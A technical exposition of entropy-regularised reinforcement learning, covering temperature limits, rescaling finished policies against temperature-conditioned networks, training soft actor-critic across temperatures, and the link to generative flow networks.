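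In other problems the high-temperature limit is not uniform. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left for a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or right for no reward. On the right it must choose among ten actions, each of which gives no reward and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, going right is worth 0.9 × τ log 10, or 2.07τ, so the odds in favour of right are exp(2.07 − 1/τ). The agent almost never goes right at τ = 0.1, but goes right 89 per cent of the time in the high-temperature limit. Its choice at the fork is most random at τ ≈ 0.48, where the two directions are equally likely. Above that temperature the entropy at the fork falls, while the total entropy of the episode keeps rising.

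With a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy at this fork approaches an even split as the temperature rises. The penalty for any lasting departure from the reference grows without bound, so the optimal policy must approach the reference in every state it visits. The reference version is therefore the better choice for a user who wants random play at high temperatures whenever episodes can end or the number of actions varies.

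In that version, the soft value falls towards the reward that the reference policy collects as the temperature rises. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes the soft value of a single decision as an S-shaped function of inverse temperature. The curve passes through the reference policy's average reward at zero and approaches the largest reward as the inverse temperature grows. At negative inverse temperatures, which describe someone who consistently prefers worse options, it falls towards the smallest reward.

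### Very low temperatures

The bounds on V limit how much reward the agent gives up. The optimal policy at temperature τ has a soft value of at least V(s, 0), and at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ) of that comes from entropy, so the policy loses at most this much reward. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) states this bound, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same limit on entropy to explain why the regularised policy is nearly optimal. The bound is very loose at low temperatures. In the one-state example at τ = 0.1, it allows a loss of 0.69, while the actual loss is 0.00045.

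The loss is so small because the softmax makes bad actions exponentially rare. Take an action whose ordinary value is below the best in its state by a gap g. Its log-probability is (Q − V)/τ. Write L for log|A|/(1 − γ). Q and V each exceed their ordinary values by between 0 and τL, so after division by τ the discrepancy is at most L:

exp(−g/τ − L) ≤ π(a | s, τ) ≤ exp(−g/τ + L).

L does not depend on τ, so the probability of an action with gap g shrinks like exp(−g/τ) as the temperature falls. It shrinks most slowly for the actions with the smallest gap.

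Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove a corresponding theorem for the total reward lost. They assume:

- finitely many states and actions, and a discount below 1;
- a reference policy that gives every action positive probability;
- a positive chance of visiting every state under any policy that gives every action positive probability.

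Let Δ be the smallest non-zero gap between the best action and a worse one, across all states. For every τ ≤ 1,

C′ · τ^(γc) · exp(−Δ/τ) ≤ reward lost ≤ C · τ^(−c) · exp(−Δ/τ).

Here c is the discounted KL divergence of the limiting policy from the reference, and C is a constant. C′ varies slightly with τ but is bounded away from zero if every state has at least one suboptimal action. The two sides differ by powers of τ but have the same exponential factor, so the exponent cannot be improved. With Δ = 1, halving the temperature from 0.2 to 0.1 should reduce the loss by a factor of about e⁵, or 148. In the one-state example, the loss falls by a factor of 147.

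The theorem is more useful as a description of the eventual rate than as an error estimate. In the one-state example, c is 6.93 and the upper bound is tighter than the older linear bound only below τ ≈ 0.03, where the actual loss is already less than 10⁻¹².

The exponential rate also depends on using an entropy penalty and a finite set of actions. With a logarithmic penalty instead, Müller and Cayci find that the loss shrinks only in proportion to τ. The same happens with continuous actions, because there is no smallest gap between the best action and the others. In the continuous version of the one-state problem, the loss is about 10τ. Reddi and colleagues' simulated robots may therefore lose noticeable reward at temperatures that would be harmless with a short list of actions.

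Jhaveri and colleagues prove that soft action-values converge steadily as τ falls to zero, in both finite and infinite problems. They leave open whether the policies also converge outside finite problems. The policy depends on the values divided by τ, so an error in the values proportional to τ does not vanish after the division.

When a finite problem has several optimal policies, the zero-temperature limit is the one closest to the reference in discounted KL divergence. With a uniform reference, this policy does not always choose equally among tied actions, although Müller and Cayci at one point describe it that way. Suppose two actions are tied, with γ = 0.9. One leads to a state where the agent can choose freely between two equally good actions forever, and the other leads to a state where only one of two actions is ever good. The first path has 6.24 more nats of discounted entropy after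 the choice, so the limiting odds in its favour are e^6.24, or about 512 to 1. Jhaveri and colleagues observed this kind of concentration in a three-state problem and restored the even split by mixing two temperatures.

### The path from random to optimal play

Between these limits, the optimal policies follow the path of an idealised learning algorithm. Let t = 1/τ. Then V/τ is the largest tG + B over all policies, which is again an upper edge of straight lines, now with slope G. So the slope of V/τ in t is the ordinary reward collected by the current optimal policy. By the same argument, the slope of Q/τ is that policy's ordinary action-value, with no entropy bonuses. Since log π = Q/τ − V/τ,

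rate of change of log π(a | s) with t = ordinary action-value of a − ordinary value of s.

The right-hand side is the advantage of action a, meaning how much more reward the agent expects from a than from an action drawn from its current policy.

This equation also defines natural policy gradient ascent in continuous time, an algorithm that raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to its advantage. Müller and Cayci prove that running it from the reference policy for time t gives exactly the optimal policy for temperature 1/t. They derive this differently, by treating the problem as a linear program over the share of time spent on each state-action pair.

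In the one-state example, the better action has an advantage of 1 − p, so p grows at the rate p(1 − p). If p = 1/2 at t = 0, the solution is p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which is the softmax at τ = 1/t.

A temperature-conditioned policy represents every stage of an idealised training run, with high temperatures corresponding to early stages and low temperatures to late ones. A real half-trained agent may not resemble the policy at any temperature, because it learns in finite steps from noisy estimates and its network generalises between states.

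### Where the policy changes fastest

In a state with two actions, the equation gives a rate of change of g · p(1 − p) with respect to 1/τ, where g is now the current gap between their ordinary values. If the gap is constant, p depends only on g/τ. On a logarithmic temperature axis, p then changes fastest at τ ≈ 0.65g, where the better action has a probability of about 0.82. The transition happens at different temperatures in different states because their gaps differ:

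| Gap between the actions | Fastest change at τ ≈ | Probability of the better action at τ = 0.1 | At τ = 1 | At τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.99995 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 1.00 | 0.99995 | 0.73 |

A network has to learn the temperature at which each state's transition occurs, and on a linear temperature axis the transitions for states with small gaps between action values are crowded together near zero.

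In most problems the gaps also change with temperature, because the agent's later behaviour does. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, give an example in which the preferred action reverses. The agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other to a bad one. In the good state it picks again, earning 1 if the number is between −0.1 and 0.1 and losing 20 otherwise. In the bad state it loses 1 whatever it does. The agent can earn 2 more in the good state, but only by confining its choice to a tenth of the range, which reduces its entropy bonus by τ log 10, or 2.3τ. The two amounts are equal just below τ = 0.9, so the agent prefers the good state at lower temperatures and the bad state at higher ones.

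At τ = 0.1 the agent practically never goes to the bad state. The probability of going there is nearly 60 per cent at τ = 1 and about 85 per cent at τ = 5, then declines towards 50 per cent as τ rises further. Zhang and colleagues found that soft actor-critic at τ = 1 settled on the wrong half of the range, while PPO, which they ran without the entropy objective for comparison, chose the right half. More exploration or longer training would not have helped soft actor-critic, because the wrong half is optimal at that temperature.

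Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in a problem with continuous actions, adding states can make any chosen distribution optimal at a selected state under the entropy objective without changing the ordinary optimal policy. The soft value is convex in temperature in every problem, but no comparable rule determines how the action probabilities in a single state vary with temperature.

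## Conditioning on temperature compared with rescaling a finished policy

Multiplying the logits of a finished softmax policy by a constant makes the policy more or less random. This needs no further training, so a temperature-conditioned network is worth building only if it gives a different policy from rescaling. The two methods give the same policy when a choice has no effect on later choices, but otherwise they can give the highest probability to different actions.

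### Rescaling is exact for a single decision

Suppose training at temperature τ₁ produced the policy π₁(a) = exp(Q_a/τ₁)/Z₁. To move it to τ₂, raise every probability to the power τ₁/τ₂ and divide by the new total. Since

π₁(a)^(τ₁/τ₂) = exp(Q_a/τ₂) × a factor common to all actions,

the result is the softmax at τ₂. For example, squaring the familiar probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 1 and renormalising gives 0.88 and 0.12, the correct policy at τ = 0.5. With a reference policy, the user first divides each probability by its reference probability, then takes the power, multiplies by the reference again and renormalises. Otherwise the operation would sharpen the reference as well.

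Rescaling is also exact in a sequence of decisions if all the actions in a state lead to the same future, as in the one-state example. But it needs the logits, so it can't correctly flatten a deterministic policy, which contains no information about which rejected action was second best. For a Gaussian policy, rescaling multiplies the variance by τ₂/τ₁, but it can't restore a second peak that the Gaussian didn't cover.

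### Why rescaling fails over several decisions

Suppose an agent makes at most two choices, with no discounting. Going left gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Going right gives no immediate reward but leads to a choice of ten actions, each giving 0.9 and ending the episode. An ordinary optimal agent goes left.

At τ = 0.5, the soft value of the state on the right is 0.5 × log(10 × exp(0.9/0.5)) = 0.9 + 0.5 × log 10, or about 2.05. The odds of going right are exp((2.05 − 1)/0.5), about 8.2 to 1, so the conditioned policy goes right with probability 0.89. A softmax over the ordinary values of 1 and 0.9 goes right with probability 0.45. The same calculations at other temperatures give the first two columns of probabilities below. The last column comes from training at τ = 0.5 and rescaling the resulting policy.

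| Temperature | Conditioned policy: probability of right | Softmax over ordinary values | Policy trained at τ = 0.5, then rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The conditioned policy switches its preference at τ ≈ 0.043, where τ log 10 equals the 0.1 of reward it gives up. Neither rescaled policy switches, because rescaling preserves the order of the probabilities. If someone trains at τ = 0.5 and then sharpens the policy to get a near-optimal agent, the resulting agent almost always goes right and collects a reward of 0.9 instead of 1.

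This happens because the logits at the fork contain Q(s, a, 0.5), which includes the bonuses for choosing at random later. Rescaling divides this number by a new temperature without recomputing the bonuses. Rescaling each token separately in a language model causes a related problem. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls the practice "myopic", and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives a case where raising the temperature lowers the entropy of the whole output.

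We can also find the conditioned policy by listing complete paths. When there is no discounting and the environment is deterministic, the optimal policy gives each path a probability proportional to exp(total reward/τ). Here one path has a total reward of 1 and ten have a total reward of 0.9 each. At τ = 0.5, the single path has weight e² ≈ 7.4 and the ten paths on the right have a combined weight of 10 × e^1.8 ≈ 60.5, so the policy goes right with probability 0.89.

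### Counting actions and anticipating mistakes

Much of this effect comes from the number of actions. With a uniform reference policy, the soft value on the right uses the average of exp(0.9/τ) over the ten actions instead of the sum. It is therefore 0.9 at every temperature. The conditioned policy then goes right with probability 0.45 at τ = 0.5, and matches the softmax over ordinary values everywhere.

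That agreement depends on the ten later actions being equally good. Suppose instead that going right leads to two actions worth 0.9 and 0. An agent at τ = 0.5 will choose the better one 86 per cent of the time. Its decision at the fork depends on how it values this state:

| Value assigned to the state on the right | Amount | Probability of going right |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the best action | 0.90 | 0.45 |
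| Soft value with entropy bonus | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Soft value with uniform reference | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Average reward the agent will collect | 0.77 | 0.39 |

A rescaled ordinary policy uses the first row, so it makes random errors but plans as if it will make none later. The same is true when a modeller adds noise to finished game-playing agents. The uniform-reference agent avoids the right-hand path partly because its values account for the mistakes it is likely to make there, and partly because they include a penalty for departing from an even split. The entropy-bonus agent's values account for the same mistakes, but the bonus outweighs them.

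So "playing at τ = 0.5" can mean at least four things in a sequential problem, all of which use a softmax at τ = 0.5. The last row, which neither standard soft value gives, is the natural choice for a player who knows about their own mistakes but gains and loses nothing from randomness itself.

### What the axioms justify

Pitis asks which assumptions lead to both the softmax and the entropy bonus. Standard expected utility theory rules out the bonus because its independence axiom makes a lottery worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. Choosing at random among ten actions worth 0.9 each should therefore be worth 0.9.

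Pitis's answer is to separate chance from choice. He applies the independence axiom only to randomness in the environment, when the agent follows a deterministic plan. Together with a requirement that the agent's preferences stay consistent over time, this yields the usual relation between an action's value and the value of the next state. Pitis also assumes that the relation still holds when the next state is one where the agent will choose at random. He then adds requirements for such states:

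- The odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values.
- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed.
- Better actions are more likely, and improving an action never lowers the value of the state.

With at least three actions and discounts below 1, these requirements hold if and only if the agent uses the softmax and the soft Bellman equation at some positive temperature. The proof starts with the odds of choosing one action over another. For three actions a, b and c, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c equal the odds of a over c. If ψ(d) is the odds for a value difference of d, then ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, which give the softmax.

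The second requirement gives the value of the state. Let f(p) be the value lost by removing an action of probability p. With two actions, the value of the state is Q₁ + f(p₂), and also Q₂ + f(p₁). Therefore

f(p₁) − f(p₂) = Q₁ − Q₂ = τ log(p₁/p₂).

The function f(p) = −τ log(1 − p) satisfies this. Pitis shows that it is the only function that also works for three actions, where the total must be the same whichever of the second and third actions is added first. Adding these amounts one action at a time produces the log-sum-exp and the entropy bonus.

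In the two-step example, each of the ten actions on the right has probability 0.1. At τ = 0.5, removing one lowers the state's value by −0.5 × log 0.9, or about 0.05, and removing nine lowers it from 2.05 to 0.9. With ordinary values, removing one of several equally good actions leaves the state's value unchanged, whether each has probability 0.1 in a set of ten or 0.5 in a set of two. The same loss then corresponds to different probabilities, which violates the second requirement. A softmax over ordinary values does satisfy the requirement on odds at each separate choice, so whether 0.45 or 0.89 is right depends on the requirement on value.

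Pitis concludes that the choice between the soft and the ordinary Bellman equation depends on whether the designer wants the agent to value its own ability to choose. If a machine drew one of the ten actions at random, the state would be worth 0.9. If the agent draws with the same probabilities itself, the state is worth 2.05. Pitis calls the difference an option premium and argues that it is justified because an agent that makes its own choices can still change its mind, for example when it learns more. Here, though, all ten rewards are equal and known, so the agent has nothing to learn and gains nothing from the option. The premium makes sense only if the model leaves something out, such as the random extra rewards in dynamic discrete choice. Pitis acknowledges that the theorem assumes choice has value and does not explain why.

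One argument for the soft equation is that the outcome probabilities don't depend on how a designer divides the problem into steps. If all eleven outcomes appear in a single menu, a softmax at τ = 0.5 picks one of the ten lesser outcomes with probability 0.89. The conditioned policy gives the same probability when the choice is split into two steps. With ordinary values, the probability is 0.89 for the single menu but 0.45 for two steps.

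This consistency is less attractive if the ten actions are near-duplicates. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) proposes rewarding the entropy of the next state instead of the action. Under this reward, choosing among the ten actions earns no bonus if they all lead to the same final state. Pitis suggests the nested logit, a model from economics that groups similar actions and uses a lower temperature within a group than between groups. If the temperature inside the group of ten is close to zero, the group is worth only slightly more than 0.9, and the agent at τ = 0.5 chooses it about 45 per cent of the time.

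Economists have also questioned whether extra options always help. *Recursive Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2012) describes two kinds of agent that plan for their own later randomness. One has a "preference for flexibility", and the other is averse to error and dislikes having bad options added to a menu. Their later paper, *Dynamic Logit With Choice Aversion* (2015), has a parameter that covers a range of attitudes to larger menus. In the standard model, every new option has a positive value because it is another chance of a large random reward. Fudenberg and Strzalecki point out that limited attention, errors in carrying out a choice, and the effort of deciding are all reasons to prefer a shorter menu. The uniform-reference soft value behaves like an averse agent, since adding an option lowers the value of a state whenever the option is worth less than the state's current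 soft value.

### Computing values at one temperature and acting at another

A policy can act at a different temperature from the one used to compute its values. In October 2025, Jhaveri and colleagues proposed a "temperature decoupling gambit" that computes soft action-values at a temperature σ and then applies a softmax at a higher temperature τ. As both temperatures fall to zero, σ/τ must also go to zero, as it does when σ = τ².

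A variant of the two-step problem shows the purpose. Going left still gives 1. Going right now leads to ten actions, one worth 1 and the others worth 0, so the two directions are equally good for an agent that makes no mistakes. With a uniform reference, picking the one good action out of ten costs a penalty of τ log 10. At low temperatures the value of going right is therefore about 1 − τ log 10, and dividing the shortfall by τ leaves log 10 however small τ becomes. The ordinary scheme favours left by 10 to 1 even in the limit. With decoupled temperatures the shortfall is σ log 10, and after division by τ it vanishes:

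| Acting temperature τ | Ordinary scheme: probability of right | Decoupled scheme with σ = τ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Limit at zero | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Jhaveri and colleagues prove that the decoupled policy converges in every state to the reference policy restricted to the best actions. With a uniform reference, the agent eventually chooses each optimal action with equal probability. When the set of actions is discrete, the whole distribution of total rewards also converges, not only its average.

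The ordinary scheme has a different limit in finite problems, and its policies may not converge in others. Its reward distributions may not converge either. In one test, the agent could choose between a certain return of 2 and an even chance of 0 or 4. Both choices have the same average return, so both are optimal in the ordinary sense. When Jhaveri and colleagues lowered the temperature from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁹, the ordinary scheme reached different reward distributions in 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, while the decoupled estimates approached the predicted mixture in both.

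The guarantee requires the reference to keep at least some fixed probability on the best actions as the temperature falls. This is easy to ensure when there are few actions but difficult when actions are continuous. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so a user can't work out from it which pair of temperatures is low enough. At any positive τ, the decoupled policy is not optimal for the objective at τ.

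Decoupling is equivalent to training at σ and then flattening the finished policy to τ. Rescaling in this direction keeps the ranking of actions from the lower temperature, σ, which is useful for getting random errors around nearly optimal play. When the set of actions is finite, a conditioned critic can be used for every such combination by entering σ as the temperature input and then dividing the action-values by τ.

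Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025), in *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, tested a related separation on Atari video games. They kept the entropy bonus in the actor's objective but removed it from the critic, which then estimated the ordinary reward that the current random policy would collect. That estimate corresponds to the 0.77 in the table of four values above. Over 20 games, with five training runs each, the change greatly improved the discrete version of soft actor-critic. The modified version's typical score was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is human performance, compared with 0.78 for DQN, a standard algorithm for these games. Tuning was part of the problem, since the version with entropy in both places could also do well when the researchers picked a fixed temperature for each game.

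Asad and colleagues also bound the distance from the soft optimum. Part of the bound is proportional to the difference between the actor's and critic's temperatures, and more training does not remove that part. Using different temperatures for the two can therefore improve a game score while moving the agent away from the policy that a conditioned network should represent.

Soft values can also mislead an agent in physical control. Zhang and colleagues used soft actor-critic to drive a simulated vehicle and trained a second critic, without entropy bonuses, on the same data. In one state where the vehicle was about to leave its path, the soft values were higher for steering further away than for correcting course, and the ordinary values gave the opposite ranking. The researchers then had the actor use the ordinary values wherever the two critics differed widely, which improved control of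 both the vehicle and a simulated quadrotor. They do not recommend this as a practical algorithm, because comparing the critics at every state is unrealistic in large problems. In other tasks, including a one-legged hopping robot, the soft values helped the agent move away from poor behaviour.

### When the training temperature changes the most likely action

*Viability of Future Actions* shows a benefit of planning for randomness that rescaling cannot reproduce. The paper trains agents at different temperatures, then removes all randomness from the finished policies by always taking the most likely action. Rescaling never changes which action is most likely, so any difference between these agents must come from training.

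The first experiment used a small grid where the agent walks past a cliff to reach a target, with the optimal policies computed directly. As the temperature rose, the most likely route moved further from the edge and took longer. Cells beside the cliff have fewer safe actions, so an agent there can collect less entropy without risking a fall. The agent therefore avoids those cells and the cells that lead to them.

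The larger experiments used soft actor-critic with ten fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 and 25 training runs at each. Training had no external disturbances. In testing, the researchers added a random number between −ε and ε to each control at every step and recorded how often the agent avoided failure over 100 episodes.

In one task the agent balances a pendulum, starting upright. The reward encourages it to lean towards 40 degrees, but the motor is too weak to hold it there, and falling to 90 degrees brings a penalty of 90 and ends the episode. The other task uses the hopping robot, with a large penalty for falling over. The average success rates include:

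| Training temperature | Pendulum, ε = 1.0 | Pendulum, ε = 2.0 | Hopper, no disturbance | Hopper, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The pendulum's controls range from −2 to 2, so a disturbance of up to 1.0 is substantial. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright, which left more room for error. The hopper results showed the same trend but varied considerably across training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33 at τ = 1.0 and ε = 0.5.

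The safer agents earned less reward. The pendulum agents stayed further from the target angle, and the hopper moved more slowly. At high temperatures, the hopper in some runs learned to stand still and collect only the reward for staying upright. Raising the temperature of a conditioned policy may therefore produce an agent that no longer attempts the task, whereas flattening a policy trained at a low temperature would leave hopping as its most likely behaviour.

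Higher temperatures do not always make an agent safer. In the cliff problem, any fixed penalty for falling eventually becomes too small compared with the entropy bonuses as the temperature rises, and the agent takes more risks. The researchers therefore recommend raising the penalty along with the temperature. In the pendulum and hopper tasks, this happens partly automatically, because a fall ends the episode and the agent loses all its later bonuses. With a uniform reference, there are no later bonuses to lose. An agent that expects its own mistakes would still have a reason to avoid the edge, but these experiments do not measure how strong that reason is on its own.

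## Training one network over a range of temperatures

The *Viability of Future Actions* experiments needed a separate set of training runs for each of ten temperatures. A conditioned network covers the whole range with one set of weights. This requires few changes to the learning algorithm, but every update has to work across temperatures at which values and gradients differ greatly in size.

### The training loop

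To condition soft actor-critic, we give the temperature to both networks as an input and add a rule for choosing it. One round of training then has these steps:

1. Draw a temperature τ from a chosen distribution.
2. Act with π(a | s, τ) for a number of steps, keeping τ fixed.
3. Store each transition: the state s, action a, reward r, next state s′ and temperature τ, with a flag if the episode ended.
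4. Draw a batch of stored transitions and assign each one a temperature, either the stored one or a new one.
5. For each transition, draw an action a′ from π(a′ | s′, τ) and compute the target y = r + γ(Q̄(s′, a′, τ) − τ log π(a′ | s′, τ)). If the episode ended, the target is just r.
6. Adjust the critic to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a, τ) and y.
7. Adjust the actor to reduce the average of τ log π(a | s, τ) − Q(s, a, τ) over actions drawn afresh from the actor.
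8. Move Q̄, the slow-moving copy of the critic, slightly towards Q.

Without the temperature input, steps 2 to 8 are ordinary soft actor-critic, as in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026), which trains two critics and combines their estimates in the target. We don't need the automatic temperature tuner, because the temperature is now an input. If there is a reference policy, log(π/π_ref) replaces log π in steps 5 and 7. If there are only a few actions, we can compute the soft value in the target exactly as a log-sum-exp and don't need an actor.

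Reddi and colleagues train their adversary this way. In each iteration they draw several temperatures from a gamma distribution and store each transition with its temperature. They shift the distribution towards lower temperatures as training proceeds.

### Reusing a transition at another temperature

Step 4 allows a transition collected at one temperature to train the network at another. Suppose an action gives no reward and leads to a state with two final actions, worth 1 and 0. With γ = 0.9, that single transition gives a target of 0.90 at τ = 0.1, 1.18 at τ = 1 and 6.70 at τ = 10.

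All three targets are valid because the temperature doesn't affect how the environment works. The critic estimates the value of the recorded action, so it doesn't matter how likely the agent was to take it. The targets depend on τ only through a′ and the entropy term, which the algorithm recomputes from the current policy. The stored reward must therefore exclude the entropy bonus, or every later target computed from it would include the bonus for the old temperature.

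Longer returns are harder to reuse at a new temperature. If the target sums rewards over five steps, the last four rewards depend on actions the agent chose at the old temperature, so they reflect the wrong policy unless the algorithm corrects for the difference. The same problem affects on-policy methods such as PPO, which learn from actions drawn from a recent version of the same policy.

Even with one-step targets, relabelling cannot supply evidence about actions the agent never took. Suppose a state has two actions whose values differ by 1. At τ = 0.1 the agent takes the worse action about once in 22,000 visits, so experience collected at that temperature provides almost no information about the action's value. At τ = 10 the agent should take that action 48 per cent of the time, and its estimate of the soft value depends heavily on the action's value.

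Relabelled transitions collected at a high temperature have a different gap, since they may rarely include the states where a cold agent spends its time. Suppose an agent reaches some state only by making 20 such choices correctly in a row. At τ = 0.1 it nearly always gets there, at τ = 1 it succeeds about once in 500 attempts, and at τ = 10 about once in 400,000.

The critic still estimates a value for an action it has never seen, and if the estimate is too high, the actor shifts probability towards that action. An agent that keeps interacting with its environment will eventually try the action and correct the error, but an agent that learns from a fixed dataset will not. Collecting data at temperatures across the whole range and relabelling between them is therefore safer than collecting it all at one temperature.

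### Which temperatures to sample

When two actions differ in value by g, the choice between them goes from nearly random to nearly certain as τ falls from 10g to g/10. If the gaps that matter range from 0.1 to 10, the useful temperatures range from about 0.01 to 100. A designer rarely knows the gaps in advance, so has to scale the temperature range with the rewards.

Over such wide ranges, the sampling rule determines which behaviour the network practises. For temperatures between 0.01 and 1:

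| Sampling rule | Share of draws below τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Uniform in τ | 9% |
| Uniform in log τ | 50% |
| Uniform in 1/τ | 91% |

Sampling uniformly in τ devotes most of the training to policies that hardly differ from each other, and sampling uniformly in 1/τ draws too few samples from the warmer half of the range. Log-uniform sampling gives each tenfold change in temperature an equal share of the training. Log τ is also usually a better network input than τ, because differences between low temperatures are very small when measured in τ.

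The temperature distribution used for acting can differ from the one used for updates. A user who only needs near-optimal play might update mostly at low temperatures and still act at high ones to find new states.

### Numerical trouble at each end

The softmax divides action-values by the temperature τ, so at τ = 0.01 an action-value of 100 becomes a logit of 10,000. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, exponentiating anything above about 88 causes an overflow. Subtracting the largest logit before exponentiating prevents this without changing the probabilities, but low temperatures still amplify estimation errors. An error of 0.05 in the gap between two action-values changes the odds by 5 per cent at τ = 1, but by a factor of 148 at τ = 0.01.

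Gradients are sensitive to temperature in the same way. In *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching*, the policy's training target includes the critic's gradient divided by the temperature, so the target grows as the temperature falls. Multiplying the loss by the temperature leaves the best policy unchanged, but it slowed training far too much as the temperature fell. Practitioners often set a minimum temperature. For example, *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) describes a controller for a pipeline-tracking underwater robot, and the controller's tuner cannot lower the temperature below 0.018.

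Both of those systems use one temperature at a time, so a poorly scaled loss only makes training faster or slower. In a conditioned network, the scale also determines which temperatures influence training most. The actor loss in step 7 is τ times the KL divergence from the softmax, so the same divergence adds a thousand times as much to the loss at τ = 10 as at τ = 0.01. Dividing the loss by τ multiplies the critic's slope by 1/τ, so low-temperature samples can produce much larger gradients than high-temperature ones.

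The critic has a similar problem at high temperatures, where entropy bonuses swamp the rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, ten actions and γ = 0.99, the largest possible soft values are:

| Temperature τ | V with entropy bonus | V/τ with entropy bonus | V with uniform reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 102 | 10,230 | 100 |
| 1 | 330 | 330 | 100 |
| 100 | 23,126 | 231 | 100 |

If the critic is wrong by 1 per cent of these amounts and predicts V, its squared error is about 1 at τ = 0.01 and 53,000 at τ = 100, so the hot samples dominate the loss in a mixed batch. If it predicts V/τ instead, the squared errors are about 10,500 and 5, and the cold samples dominate. Dividing V by 1 + τ keeps the largest value between 101 and 229 over the whole range.

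A uniform reference policy removes the imbalance without any division. It also makes high-temperature policies easy to learn, since an error of 1 in an action-value changes the odds of choosing that action by only 1 per cent at τ = 100. At τ = 0.01, the same error changes the odds by a factor of e^100. Rescaling the network's output does not remove this sensitivity, because a low-temperature policy depends on tiny differences in value. A conditioned network can help at low temperatures because the same weights also learn from more varied experience at higher temperatures.

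### Generative flow networks

The most direct evidence on how to build such a network comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021. A GFlowNet constructs an object, such as a molecule, one piece at a time, and is trained to produce each finished object x with probability proportional to its positive reward R(x). Chemists find this useful because a computed reward only roughly predicts how a molecule will perform in the laboratory, so a varied set of good candidates is safer than a single favourite.

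The method treats probability like water flowing through a network of pipes. Water enters at the empty object, divides at each choice, and leaves at the finished objects. The outflow at each finished object x equals its reward R(x), so the total inflow Z is the sum of all the rewards. At each choice, the forward policy P_F picks a pipe with probability proportional to its flow. The backward policy P_B gives the probability that water reaching an object came by each route.

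Suppose a generator can make two objects, AB with a reward of 3 and C with a reward of 1. It can make AB by starting with A and adding B or by starting with B and adding A, and it makes C in a single step. The total flow is 4. If the backward policy gives AB's two routes equal probability, each route carries a flow of 1.5, so the generator should start with A, B or C with probabilities 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. It then makes AB three times as often as C.

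In practice there are far too many objects to add up the rewards, so a network learns the flows from sampled construction paths. The usual training rule, trajectory balance, requires that for every path

Z × (product of P_F along the path) = R(x) × (product of P_B along the path).

On the route through A, this gives 4 × 0.375 = 3 × 0.5. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. Like the one-step soft target, the loss applies to paths generated by any policy, provided that training eventually covers every path.

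### Why this is a soft control problem

Users often sample in proportion to R(x)^β instead of R(x), because a large β concentrates the samples on the best objects. In the example, β = 2 raises AB's share from 3/4 to 9/10. This β is an inverse temperature. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the optimal soft policy weights each path by exp(total reward/τ), as in the two-step problem of the previous section. If the only reward is log R(x) at the end, this weight equals R(x)^(1/τ), so β = 1/τ. *SkillFlow* (2026) states this equivalence as a theorem.

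The equivalence needs a correction when an object has several construction paths, as Deleu (2025) explains in *Generative Flow Networks*. Ordinary entropy-regularised control spreads probability over paths, so it favours objects with many paths. In the example at τ = 1, AB's two paths have weight 3 each and the third path has weight 1, so AB's share is 6/7 instead of 3/4.

The remedy is to add τ log P_B to the reward along each path. Each path to an object then has weight R(x)^β times its backward probability. Those backward probabilities sum to 1, so the object's total weight is R(x)^β, as intended. The factor τ matters for a conditioned network, because adding log P_B without it makes AB's share at β = 2 0.82 instead of 0.90. Once the backward policy is fixed, so is the reward at each temperature, and *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) uses this to train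 the forward policy with standard reinforcement learning.

With the correction, the logarithm of the flow through a state equals V(s, τ)/τ, and log Z is its value at the initial state. A GFlowNet therefore learns soft values divided by the temperature. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (2025) notes that predicting the logarithm is natural because flows are always positive, and reports that losses comparing the flows themselves led to a less accurate match to the rewards.

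### A scheduler with a temperature input

In *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets*, Zhang, Rainone and colleagues (2023) conditioned a GFlowNet on temperature to schedule computer programs. The task is to assign a program's operations to four identical devices and order them so that the program finishes quickly. Running every candidate schedule on real hardware is slow, so they trained on a simplified simulation. They wanted many different good schedules, in case some that did well in the simulation ran slowly on real hardware.

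One scheduling paper sets log R = (U − m)/τ, where U is a schedule's speedup over a single device and m is the number of devices. At τ = 1, a schedule with a speedup of 3.3 is 1.1 times as likely as one with 3.2. At τ = 0.01, it is about 22,000 times as likely.

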